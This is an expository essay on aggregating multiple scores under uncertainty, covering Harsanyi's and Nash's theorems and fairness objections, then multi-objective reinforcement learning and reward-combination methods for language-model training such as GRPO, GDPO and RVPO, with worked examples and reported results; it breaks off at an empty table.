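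Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that Chakravarty's indices have the more sensible trade-offs but finds that the Human Development Index has the more sensible rankings. An index can do better on one than the other because a trade-off compares small changes within one country, while a ranking compares countries that may differ widely in every respect. For example, dropping the logarithm makes high incomes count for more. With $r = 1/2$, going from $50,000 to $100,000 a head raises the income term by 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the logarithmic component in the old index. This could move a very rich country with mediocre schools far up the rankings.

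Both halves of the paradox depend on a judgement about what is "more sensible", and Zambrano assesses rankings by how well they reflect human capabilities, the idea behind the index. Someone who cared mainly about the price of a year of life in poor countries might accept a few odd rankings. Zambrano proposes finding the axioms behind the bad trade-offs and the bad rankings, removing them, and asking the public what the trade-offs should be. The earlier paper had already suggested doing this by keeping the multiplicative form, replacing the logarithm with a family of functions that includes it, and choosing among those functions by public debate. The debate would have to settle whose answers count, since people in Zimbabwe and Qatar may put very different prices on a year of life.

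## Combining scores when outcomes are uncertain

When outcomes are uncertain, the geometric mean can rank options differently depending on whether a designer combines the criteria before or after averaging over outcomes. Suppose one option has an even chance of scoring (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) on two criteria, and another scores (0.4, 0.4) for certain. Both outcomes of the gamble have a geometric mean of 0.3, so the sure option ranks higher if the designer combines the criteria first. If the designer averages over outcomes first, the gamble's expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), whose geometric mean is 0.5, so the gamble ranks higher. The arithmetic mean gives the gamble 0.5 in either order.

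The order can also matter in the running example. Suppose the designer compares answer C with a gamble that is equally likely to turn out like A or like B. With the arithmetic mean, the two tie at 0.617 in either order. With the geometric mean, C scores 0.581, while the gamble scores 0.516 if the designer combines first and 0.582 if the designer averages first. For every power mean with $p \le 1$, averaging first gives a result at least as high as combining first, by Jensen's inequality for concave functions.

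Welfare economists call combining first the *ex post* approach and averaging first the *ex ante* approach. Since the 1950s they have argued about which to use, mostly because of a theorem by John Harsanyi that seems to make the choice unnecessary.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A ranking of lotteries *obeys expected utility* if it is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies *independence*. Independence means that if lottery $p$ ranks above lottery $q$, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to a change of unit and zero.

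Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state Harsanyi's theorem for individuals and society. For criteria, it has three conditions:

1. *Expected utility for each criterion*: the ranking of lotteries on each criterion obeys expected utility, with a utility function $U_i$.
2. *Expected utility overall*: the overall ranking obeys expected utility too, with a utility function $W$.
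3. *Unanimous indifference*: if two lotteries tie on every criterion, they tie overall.

It follows that there are constants $a_i$ and $b$ such that, for every lottery $p$,

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i U_i(p) + b.$$

d'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof. By unanimous indifference, $W(p)$ depends only on the list of expected utilities $u = (U_1(p), \dots, U_n(p))$, so we can write it as $F(u)$. If another lottery has the list $v$, a mixture that gives the first lottery with probability $\lambda$ has the list $\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$. Since $W$ is also an expected value,

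$$F(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) = \lambda F(u) + (1-\lambda)F(v).$$

The possible lists form a convex set, and a function on a convex set with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The weights can be zero or negative. If the designer also requires an option to rank above another whenever it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. They may still not be unique. For instance, if two criteria rank every lottery identically, only their total weight matters.

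The first example shows where the geometric mean conflicts with the theorem. If the scores are utilities, a coin flip between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is as good as a sure 0.5 on each criterion, so by unanimous indifference it ties with (0.5, 0.5) overall. By symmetry, the flip's two outcomes tie with each other, so under expected utility the flip is as good as either of them. Therefore (0.9, 0.1) must tie with (0.5, 0.5). Anyone who prefers the balanced outcome has to give up one of the conditions. Combining the scores before averaging over the outcomes violates unanimous indifference, while averaging each score first violates expected utility overall.

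### Scores and utilities

A judge's honesty score is a utility in this sense only if, considering honesty alone, an answer that scores 0.5 is exactly as good as a 50/50 chance of getting an answer that scores 0 or one that scores 1. Few judges have instructions that specify whether their scores should work this way.

Amartya Sen made a related objection to Harsanyi. A utility function $U$ orders lotteries in the same way as $U^3$ or $e^U$, and is special only in that it can be calculated by taking expected values. It describes attitudes to risk, and nothing in the axioms makes it a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Mongin and Pivato reply that this shows only that $U$ might fail to measure such differences, and that extra axioms can ensure that it does measure them. Without those axioms, the result is a sum of transformed utilities, which is still separable.

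Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with ranking finished answers by a weighted geometric mean. If the utility of each criterion is the logarithm of its score, the weighted sum of utilities is the logarithm of that mean. But the designer must then rank uncertain options by their expected logarithm, which can give a different ranking from the expected geometric mean. For example, suppose one option is certain to score 0.5 on every criterion, and another has an even chance of scoring 0.1 on every criterion or 1 on every criterion. The gamble has the higher expected geometric mean, 0.55, but its expected logarithm is lower, equal to that of a certain score of about 0.316. Applying $f^{-1}$ (here, the exponential) to each outcome's weighted sum therefore preserves the ranking of finished answers but can change the ranking of uncertain options.

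The theorem also does not determine the weights. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens found axioms that require rescaling each individual's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them with equal weights.

### Unanimity between criteria

The next table shows three options whose scores depend on a fair coin. The example comes from the economist Peter Diamond, and Ben-Porath and colleagues later developed it.

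| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Alternating | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| All or nothing | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Let the two scores be helpfulness and honesty. The alternating and all-or-nothing options both give each criterion an even chance of success, so unanimous indifference makes them tie. But a designer who thinks helpfulness is worth little without honesty will prefer all or nothing, because it produces a good answer half the time, while the alternating option always produces an answer that is either useless or dishonest. The same two coin flips determine the sign of $k$ in multiplicative utility, where indifference between them meant that the objective was a sum, so accepting unanimous indifference commits the designer to a sum.

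Rejecting it can mean choosing an option with a lower expected score on every criterion, as in this example from Mongin and Pivato, with their numbers divided by 100. One option is equally likely to score (0.09, 0.81) or (0.81, 0.09), and another is equally likely to score (0.25, 0.64) or (0.64, 0.25). The first has the higher expected score on both criteria, 0.45 against 0.445. But the expected power mean with $p = 1/2$ is 0.360 for the first and 0.423 for the second, so combining the scores before taking the expectation selects the second.

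This is hard to defend if the scores belong to two people, because both would vote for the first option. That objection doesn't apply if the scores measure two criteria. The expected score on each criterion leaves out how often an answer does well on both at once, which is what matters if an answer needs both. So for criteria, unanimity seems the right condition to drop, and the designer should combine the scores before taking the expectation.

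Unanimity is even less reliable when separate judges supply the probabilities as well as the scores. Mongin and Pivato show that no overall ranking can both obey expected utility and respect the unanimous preferences of two judges who have different utilities and different probabilities but agree on at least one comparison.

They also give an example where following both judges is plainly a mistake. Three states have probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One judge learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false, so together they know that the second is true. One option pays 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second. The other pays 100 only in the second. Each judge alone sees a 96% chance that the first option will pay and prefers it, but their combined information shows that it will pay nothing.

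### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash approached the problem from the side of the parties instead of an impartial observer. In a bargaining problem, two parties choose from a set of possible pairs of expected utilities, and each gets a known fallback, $d_1$ or $d_2$, if they fail to agree. The set is convex because they can agree to toss a coin. Nash's solution has four axioms:

1. *Efficiency*: no available pair is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
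2. *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same.
3. *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero of one party's utility converts the solution in the same way and changes nothing else.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing pairs that the parties did not choose does not change their choice. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different, since it concerns how a rule ranks two options.)

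If both parties can gain from agreeing, only one solution satisfies all four. It maximises the product of the gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

among the pairs that leave neither party below its fallback.

To prove this, we use scale invariance to move the fallback to (0, 0) and choose units in which the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can have a sum above 2. If one did, moving slightly from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, and by convexity the resulting pair would be available. We can therefore enlarge the set to a symmetric one that still contains no pair with a sum above 2. Symmetry and efficiency require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set. Since the original set also contains (1, 1), the fourth axiom requires choosing it there too.

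The fallback therefore serves as the zero for each score, and because the units can be changed freely, the parties' gains over the fallback must be multiplied, as scores with a true zero were. Suppose the parties can choose any lottery between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). With a fallback of (0, 0), they toss a fair coin. With a fallback of (0.3, 0), the solution is (0.65, 0.35), which gives the first party's favourite outcome a probability of 69%.

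The right fallback for criteria is unclear. Refusing to answer, a natural candidate, may already score perfectly on harmlessness. No answer can then improve on that score, so the product of gains is never positive. A fallback of zero on every criterion gives the ordinary geometric mean, but the designer then has to define zero. Sprumont (2018) derives a family of Nash products by requiring that the ranking of two uncertain options not change when a new outcome becomes possible, provided everyone finds the new outcome at least as good as their original worst outcome. This approach suits cases where the best relevant outcome is hard to identify.

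Scale invariance is also less natural outside bargaining. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that the axiom is questionable when an outsider, such as a designer, supplies the welfare function. Even then, replacing it with homogeneity and the full fourth axiom still leads to a weighted product.

### The assumption that separates the two theorems

Harsanyi and Nash both assume that each party's preferences follow expected utility theory, and both respect unanimous preferences between lotteries. Harsanyi also requires the overall ranking to satisfy the independence axiom, while Nash does not, and instead requires invariance to separate changes in the units of each party's utility.

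The outcomes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a product of 0.09, so under the Nash product, independence would require a coin flip between them to tie with each. But the flip gives expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so the Nash product ranks it strictly higher. A sum with fixed weights satisfies independence, but doubling one party's utilities can change which option it ranks first, while the Nash product's ranking stays the same. No rule can satisfy independence, stay unaffected by separate changes to each party's unit, and treat the parties symmetrically. Independence leads to a weighted sum, and requiring that sum to be unaffected by separate changes of unit puts all the weight on one party, which is dictatorship.

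Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) expresses the same difference in terms of timing. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two sets of options a group faces. Myerson's linearity condition requires the group to reach the same expected utilities whether it settles its plan before the toss or after it. Any rule that satisfies both linearity and efficiency must maximize a weighted sum of utilities. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the rules satisfying both conditions are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum and break ties in an egalitarian way.

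### Diamond's objection

In 1967 Diamond used the first two options in the table, treating the scores as two people's utilities, to argue against expected utility for society. The fixed option always gives the benefit to the first person, while the alternating option chooses who gets it by a coin flip. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 1 in every case, so the options tie. Diamond preferred the alternating option because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

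Harsanyi replied that social decisions should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that gives people their genes and upbringing. The argument for tossing a coin also seems to lead to endless tosses. Once the coin has chosen the first person, the original choice between giving them the benefit and tossing a coin returns, and fairness seems to require another toss.

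Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that a second toss would be unfair to the winner. Both people had an equal chance before the first toss, but they no longer have equal claims after it. The decision maker therefore has to remember what could have happened. The same reply applies to the natural lottery, because society need not toss a coin if both people have already had an equal chance by nature.

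Suppose a decision maker maximizes the product of two people's expected utilities. The two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, for expected utilities of 7 each. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would instead produce 10 and 3, a product of 30. A decision maker who maximizes the product again after the toss will therefore abandon the plan.

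The decision maker can keep the planned division by adding to each person's utility what that person would have received had the coin landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. The product of the two totals is then 14 × 14 = 196 for the planned division and 12 × 15 = 180 for the alternative.

Epstein and Segal then replace independence with two other axioms. The first is a weaker form of independence. It requires that if two lotteries are equally good for society, mixing them in proportions 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as mixing them in the reverse proportions. The second contradicts independence. It requires that if people also disagree about which of the two lotteries is better, an even mixture is better than either, whereas independence would make all three equally good. Together with continuity and a Pareto condition, these axioms lead to a quadratic function of the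 individuals' utilities. The theory does not specify the date from which to count past chances, so two people who accept it may still disagree about whether a lottery should be held.

d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a compromise by Ben-Porath and colleagues, who average the two orders of evaluation. Using the minimum as the rule, the fixed option scores 0 in both orders and the all-or-nothing option scores 0.5 in both. The alternating option scores 0 if we combine first and 0.5 if we average first, so it gets 0.25. Many people would accept that ranking, and neither order produces it alone. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, raise a broader version of the worry, that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's theorem can overlook distribution.

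Diamond's objection has little force when the scores measure criteria such as honesty, because a criterion has no claim to a fair chance. Nobody is better off because a coin decided whether their answer would be useless or dishonest. But the objection applies in full if the scores represent the interests of different users.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant has defended averaging over outcomes first and then taking a geometric mean, in a series of forum posts on what he calls *geometric rationality*. He treats the members of a group, or one person's conflicting desires, as parties to a Nash bargain. Harsanyi had argued that an impartial person would imagine an equal chance of being anyone and maximise the average utility. Garrabrant keeps the uncertainty about who one is but takes the geometric mean over it.

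*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* retells Garrabrant's main example, a married couple deciding where to live. The husband prefers Boston and the wife Atlanta, and there is some chance of a job in San Francisco, which would suit the husband very well. Suppose the chance is 80% and San Francisco is worth 1 to the husband and 0.2 to the wife. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative.

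| Plan | Husband | Wife | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Boston | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.235 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.192 |

When choosing only between Boston and Atlanta, the couple prefers Boston. When there is also a chance they will end up in San Francisco, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because the husband already does well in most of the possible outcomes. This violates independence, since mixing both cities with the same third option reverses their order. Under an equally weighted sum, Boston ranks higher in both cases.

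The standard objection is that such a couple can lose money for nothing. It plans on Atlanta, the job falls through, and someone offers to switch the plan to Boston for a small fee. If the couple evaluates the two cities afresh, it accepts, paying for a plan it could have had for free. Garrabrant answers that the couple should refuse, because Atlanta was the wife's share of a bargain that gave the husband a good chance of San Francisco. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that dropping independence need not make an agent exploitable, and adds that agents whose policies remain stable on reflection may be the ones that violate independence.

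The defence works, but it is the same fix that Epstein and Segal made to the product, and it has the same drawback. The agent's choice between Boston and Atlanta depends on a possibility that no longer exists, so the agent has to keep a record of past chances. Two agents with the same values and present options can choose differently because one of them once had a chance at a job.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* accepts this but raises two difficulties with the fallback points. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the agent has to exclude options that leave anyone below their fallback before it maximises the product. With three or more parties, a fallback is also hard to define, because some of them may cooperate without the others.

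When people must share a decision, these drawbacks may be acceptable for the sake of fairness. They are harder to justify when the scores are one designer's criteria, because the designer usually needs each answer to be balanced.

### Geometric averages over outcomes

Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* considers taking the geometric average over possible outcomes instead of over criteria, which replaces the expected value $\sum_s p_s x_s$ with $\prod_s x_s^{p_s}$. The proposal is motivated by gambles that compound. If a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, one toss raises your expected wealth by 5%. But over many tosses, your wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss, because the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.949.

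If a designer uses a geometric average for both the outcomes and the criteria, the order of the two steps no longer matters. In the first example, the geometric average over the coin flip is 0.3 on each criterion, and combining these gives 0.3, the same as combining the criteria first. In general, the two orders agree when both steps use the same transforming function $f$, which is Aczél's bisymmetry with outcomes in place of judges. With geometric averages, the designer maximises the expected sum of the logarithms of the scores, which is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

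Zeros cause difficulty here too, because any chance of a zero, however small, makes an option worth zero under this rule. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* notes that if no event has a probability of exactly zero, all real options tie. One could choose the option with the lowest probability of zero and use the geometric average only to break ties, but then a tiny difference in the chance of a zero would override everything else. A positive lower limit on scores would avoid this, though the ranking could then depend heavily on where the designer sets it.

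### Returns over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward after each one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the return is the total reward over one run, or episode. If the reward at step $t$ is a list of scores $r_t$, the return is a list too, and a designer can apply a rule $W$ in three places. The formulas leave out discounting, which reduces the value of later rewards.

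| What the rule combines | Objective | Splits into a reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The scores at each step | $E\left[\sum_t W(r_t)\right]$ | yes |
| The totals in each episode (*expected welfare*) | $E\left[W\left(\sum_t r_t\right)\right]$ | only if the agent's state includes the totals so far |
| The expected totals (*welfare of expected returns*) | $W\left(E\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right)$ | not in general |

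When $W$ is a weighted sum, all three are the same. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses expected welfare, with the geometric mean as its main example. It compares a policy that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The first policy has the higher welfare of expected returns, although one of the two users gets nothing in every episode. Its expected welfare is zero, so the second policy is better by that measure.

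Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the rule is non-linear, and that one must optimise the welfare of expected returns. This is too strong as a general claim. Their objective guarantees fair prospects, which may be enough if the same users return for many episodes, but it can give a high score to a policy that treats one user or another badly in every episode. This is the same disagreement that Diamond raised, and non-linearity alone cannot settle it.

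The welfare of expected returns does not fit standard training methods, which maximise an expected sum of rewards. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between an action that scores (0.9, 0.1) and one that scores (0.1, 0.9). Under the geometric mean of expected scores, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives 0.5, while either action alone gives 0.3. No assignment of rewards can make the coin toss better than both actions, whatever information the agent has, because its expected reward is the average of the two actions' rewards.

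Near a given policy, however, the objective behaves like a weighted sum of the expected returns, whose weights are the rule's exchange rates at that point. Training can therefore take small steps and recalculate the weights as the policy changes. Siddique and colleagues leave a trained policy as it is and adjust its action probabilities during use. Their rule is a generalised Gini, which gives the most weight to the lowest return. They add the total of each reward so far to the agent's state, so that its decisions can depend on past rewards, and maximise a simpler objective that is locally a lower bound on the improvement.

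Expected welfare is easier to split but can be harder to optimise. Suppose an agent acts twice and each time chooses between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the objective is the geometric mean of the totals, the best second action is the one it did not take first. A reward that does not depend on the past cannot reproduce this, because it ranks the second actions the same way in both cases. Once the state includes the totals, the designer can reward each step with the resulting increase in $W$ of the totals, and these rewards add up to the final value.

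The enlarged state can take very many values, though. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean, even when nothing is random. In their proof, the agent hands out indivisible items to users one at a time, and its best policy maximises the product of the users' utilities. That allocation problem is already known to be hard to approximate arbitrarily closely. By contrast, an algorithm can efficiently find the best policy for the geometric mean of expected returns when there are few enough states and actions to list, because randomising who gets each item in effect makes the items divisible.

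Fan and colleagues also adapt Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action. Their version estimates a list of future rewards and chooses the action with the best combined total of past and future. In two simulated environments, it achieved a higher expected geometric mean than the best weighted sum did.

When the scores are for criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, combining their totals over a conversation can favour a harmful answer. Suppose an assistant's first nine answers have total scores of 3 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, and its next answer can score (0.9, 0.1) or (0.6, 0.6). The products of the new totals are 3.9 × 8.1 = 31.6 and 3.6 × 8.6 = 31.0, so the geometric mean of the totals is higher with the harmful answer, because the earlier answers were so safe. Judged alone, the harmful answer has a geometric mean of 0.3 and the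 other has 0.6. A designer who wants every answer to be safe should therefore combine the scores for each answer first and then add the results over the conversation, which also gives the agent an ordinary reward for each answer.

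## Combining rewards in language-model training

In most reinforcement learning of language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training method turns their scores into *advantages*. An answer's advantage is positive if it did better than the rest of its group and negative if it did worse. The update then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several criteria, each with its own score, called a reward, a designer can combine the rewards either before or after comparing the answers with each other, and the choice affects which answer ranks highest.

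### Three methods

The most common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In its usual form with several criteria, it adds up the weighted scores of each answer and then normalises the totals within the group. If answer $g$ scores $x_{gi}$ on criterion $i$, then

$$S_g = \sum_i w_i x_{gi}, \qquad A_g = \frac{S_g - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{sd}(S)},$$

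where the mean and the standard deviation run over the answers to one prompt.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that this discards too much. Suppose there are two pass/fail criteria and two answers. The answers may pass 0 and 1 checks, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, and in all three cases GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) instead normalises each criterion separately and then adds or averages:

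$$z_{gi} = \frac{x_{gi} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad A_g = \sum_i w_i z_{gi}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on criterion $i$. An answer that passes both checks now scores 1.41 against one that passes neither, twice what it would score for passing only one. A last step normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts so that advantages do not grow with the number of criteria.

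*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for continuous scores. If the other answers stay the same, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its scores. This is a defect only if the total is the wrong objective. A designer who values a point of honesty as much as a point of helpfulness should want two answers with equal totals to get equal advantages.

GDPO has ties of its own, because a high normalised score can still compensate for a low one. RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization), which Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, developed at Apple, replaces the average with a soft minimum:

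$$A_g = -\frac{1}{k} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k z_{gi}}\right), \qquad k > 0.$$

Two answers with normalised scores of (2, −2) and (0, 0) both average 0, so GDPO treats them alike. With $k = 1$, the soft minimum is $-\ln\big((e^{-2} + e^{2})/2\big)$, or about −1.33, for the first answer and 0 for the second. In the first answer, the lower score carries about 98% of the weight, so a small gain in it raises the soft minimum far more than an equal gain in the higher score.

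This is the exponential mean with $\beta = -k$, so it moves from the average towards the lowest score as $k$ grows. When the normalised scores are close together, this mean is roughly their average minus $k/2$ times their variance, which explains the method's name. The approximation is poor for the scores (2, −2), where it gives −2.

### One family of means

Montero and colleagues point out that these rules belong to a single family. Let $u_i = e^{z_i}$. Then the average of the normalised scores is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the $u_i$,

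$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i = \ln \left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/n},$$

and the soft minimum is the logarithm of their power mean with $p = -k$. So GDPO sits at $p = 0$, RVPO at negative $p$ and the hard minimum at $p = -\infty$.

Every arithmetic mean is the logarithm of a geometric mean of exponentials, but this identity does not give GDPO the geometric mean's protection against a very low score, because exponentials are never zero. In a group of 16 answers, a normalised score cannot fall below $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.87, so its exponential cannot fall below 0.02. A designer who wants the geometric mean of the original scores has to take it before normalising, since normalised scores are often negative. GTAlign does this with its two welfare scores, and *C-MORAL* (2026) with the properties of candidate molecules.

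### How the other answers affect the ranking

The table shows results for a group of answers A, B and C, and for the same group plus answer D, which scores zero on everything. The weights are equal, the entries in GDPO's column are averages, and the figures leave out the final normalisation over the batch.

| Rule | Group | A | B | C | Order of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A, B, C | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 | A, C, B |
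| GRPO | A, B, C, D | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.58 | A, C, B |
| GDPO | A, B, C | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.00 | A, C, B |
| GDPO | A, B, C, D | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | B, C, A |
| RVPO, $k = 1$ | A, B, C | −0.29 | −0.85 | −0.02 | C, A, B |
| RVPO, $k = 1$ | A, B, C, D | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.48 | C, B, A |

Under GRPO, D cannot change the order of the other three, because normalising a total never changes the order. But D can change the sign of an advantage, so training would make B less likely in the first group and more likely in the second.

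Under GDPO, adding D reverses the order, as it did when the designer rescaled each criterion by the best and worst available answers. This happens because GDPO ranks the answers to a given prompt by a weighted sum of their original scores, with weights $w_i/\sigma_i$. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives this form for the objective as a whole. The exchange rate between two criteria is therefore the ratio of their weights multiplied by the inverse ratio of their spreads. In the group without D, a point of harmlessness is worth 0.61 points of helpfulness. Adding D raises this to 1.50, because D widens the spread of helpfulness much more than that of harmlessness.

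With GDPO, the relative weight of each reward depends on the sampled answers. When all the answers to a prompt have nearly the same harmlessness score, a trivial difference in harmlessness counts as much as a large difference in helpfulness. If the harmlessness scores are identical, they have no effect, even if all the answers are dangerous.

More surprisingly, the soft minimum ranks B last in the group of three, although B is perfectly balanced and wins under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum of the original scores. B has the lowest helpfulness and honesty in the group, so its normalised scores are −1.34, −1.07 and 1.22. Even the hard minimum of normalised scores puts A, at −1.22, above B, at −1.34, although A scores only 0.1 on harmlessness. Both rules penalise an answer for falling far behind its group on a criterion, not for scoring badly on it in absolute terms. To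 enforce an absolute standard such as "no answer may be this dangerous", the designer has to apply the minimum or the geometric mean to the original scores.

Normalisation discards the most information when groups are smallest. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two, GRPO depends only on pairwise comparisons. Normalising two unequal rewards always gives the same pair of values, one positive and one negative, however far apart the rewards were. When groups of two are scored on several criteria, GDPO is therefore a weighted majority vote among the criteria, and it can produce the cycles that Condorcet found in majority voting.

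### Which axioms survive

The next table shows how each method ranks the answers to one prompt. In the monotonicity and separability rows, the group's means and standard deviations are held fixed.

| Property | GRPO | GDPO | RVPO | Hard minimum of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, with equal weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Separability | yes | yes | yes | no |
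| Unaffected by a separate shift of zero for each criterion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unaffected by a separate change of unit for each criterion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of two answers independent of the rest of the group | yes | no | no | no |

The last two rows are connected because, when each reward's unit and zero point are arbitrary, a symmetric rule must rank all options equally unless its comparison of two options also depends on other options, as in GDPO and RVPO.

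In practice, changing one answer's score under GDPO also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so monotonicity can fail. Suppose three answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on honesty. After normalising, the first leads the third by 2.45. If the first answer's score rises to 0.9, the standard deviation grows by a larger proportion than the raw lead, so the normalised lead shrinks to 2.41. If the third answer's advantage on another criterion almost offsets the original lead, this increase in honesty can put the first answer behind the third overall. The effect is small, but a designer who chose GDPO for the axioms it satisfies should know about it.

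Montero and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the variance from the average. This rule violates monotonicity much more seriously. With $\beta = 1$, normalised scores of (2, −2) give −4 and (3, −2) give −5.75, so improving one criterion without worsening the other lowers the result. The soft minimum never does this when the group statistics are fixed.

Multiplying a criterion's scores by a weight only changes their unit. GDPO and RVPO remove units when they normalise, so a weight applied before that step has no effect. The designer has to apply it to the normalised scores instead.

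### GDPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to write correct function calls in a required format. They sampled four answers per prompt and trained each model five times with each method. On a public function-calling benchmark, the smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its answers were correctly formatted 76.3% and 80.7% of the time, respectively. The larger model's accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO.

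The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately also made format count for more. A larger weight on format under GRPO might have had a similar effect.

In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had 29.8% accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. Training with GRPO reduced these figures to 23.1% and 10.8%, and training with GDPO reduced them to 29.4% and 6.5%, so GDPO avoided almost all of the accuracy loss seen with GRPO. For two larger models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers on all ten model-benchmark pairs, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on four of them. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore too strong for accuracy.

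Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, because staying short is so much easier than solving the problem. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. If $c$ and $l$ are the pass/fail scores for correctness and length, this changes the aggregation rule from $c + wl$ to $c + wcl$, which contains an interaction term like the one in multilinear utility. The new rule rewards brevity only in correct answers, which a weighted sum of $c$ and $l$ cannot do.

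*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GDPO essential when rewards have very different scales, and shows that TRL, a widely used training library, offers it as a single setting. The case for GDPO is weaker when the scales are alike. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on tasks where every criterion is pass/fail. On short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 36.5% of problems after training with GDPO, and on 42.5% after training with GRPO, which used the share of tests passed as its reward. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.6% with either method. On two collections of prompts, where each prompt contained several instructions, GDPO trailed GRPO by 0.3 and 0.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

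One possible reason for GDPO's weak result on the Python problems is that normalising inflates rare outcomes. If one answer in eight passes a test, its normalised score is 2.65, but if four pass, each scores only 1. Tests that nearly all the model's answers pass, or nearly all fail, can then dominate the comparison between particular answers.

### The soft minimum on medical questions

Montero and colleagues tested RVPO mainly on medical questions. Each training prompt came with a rubric of 5 to 17 criteria, and a language model judged whether an answer met each one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and five random seeds per method. Every 50 steps they tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions with its own rubrics. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

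| Training signal | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
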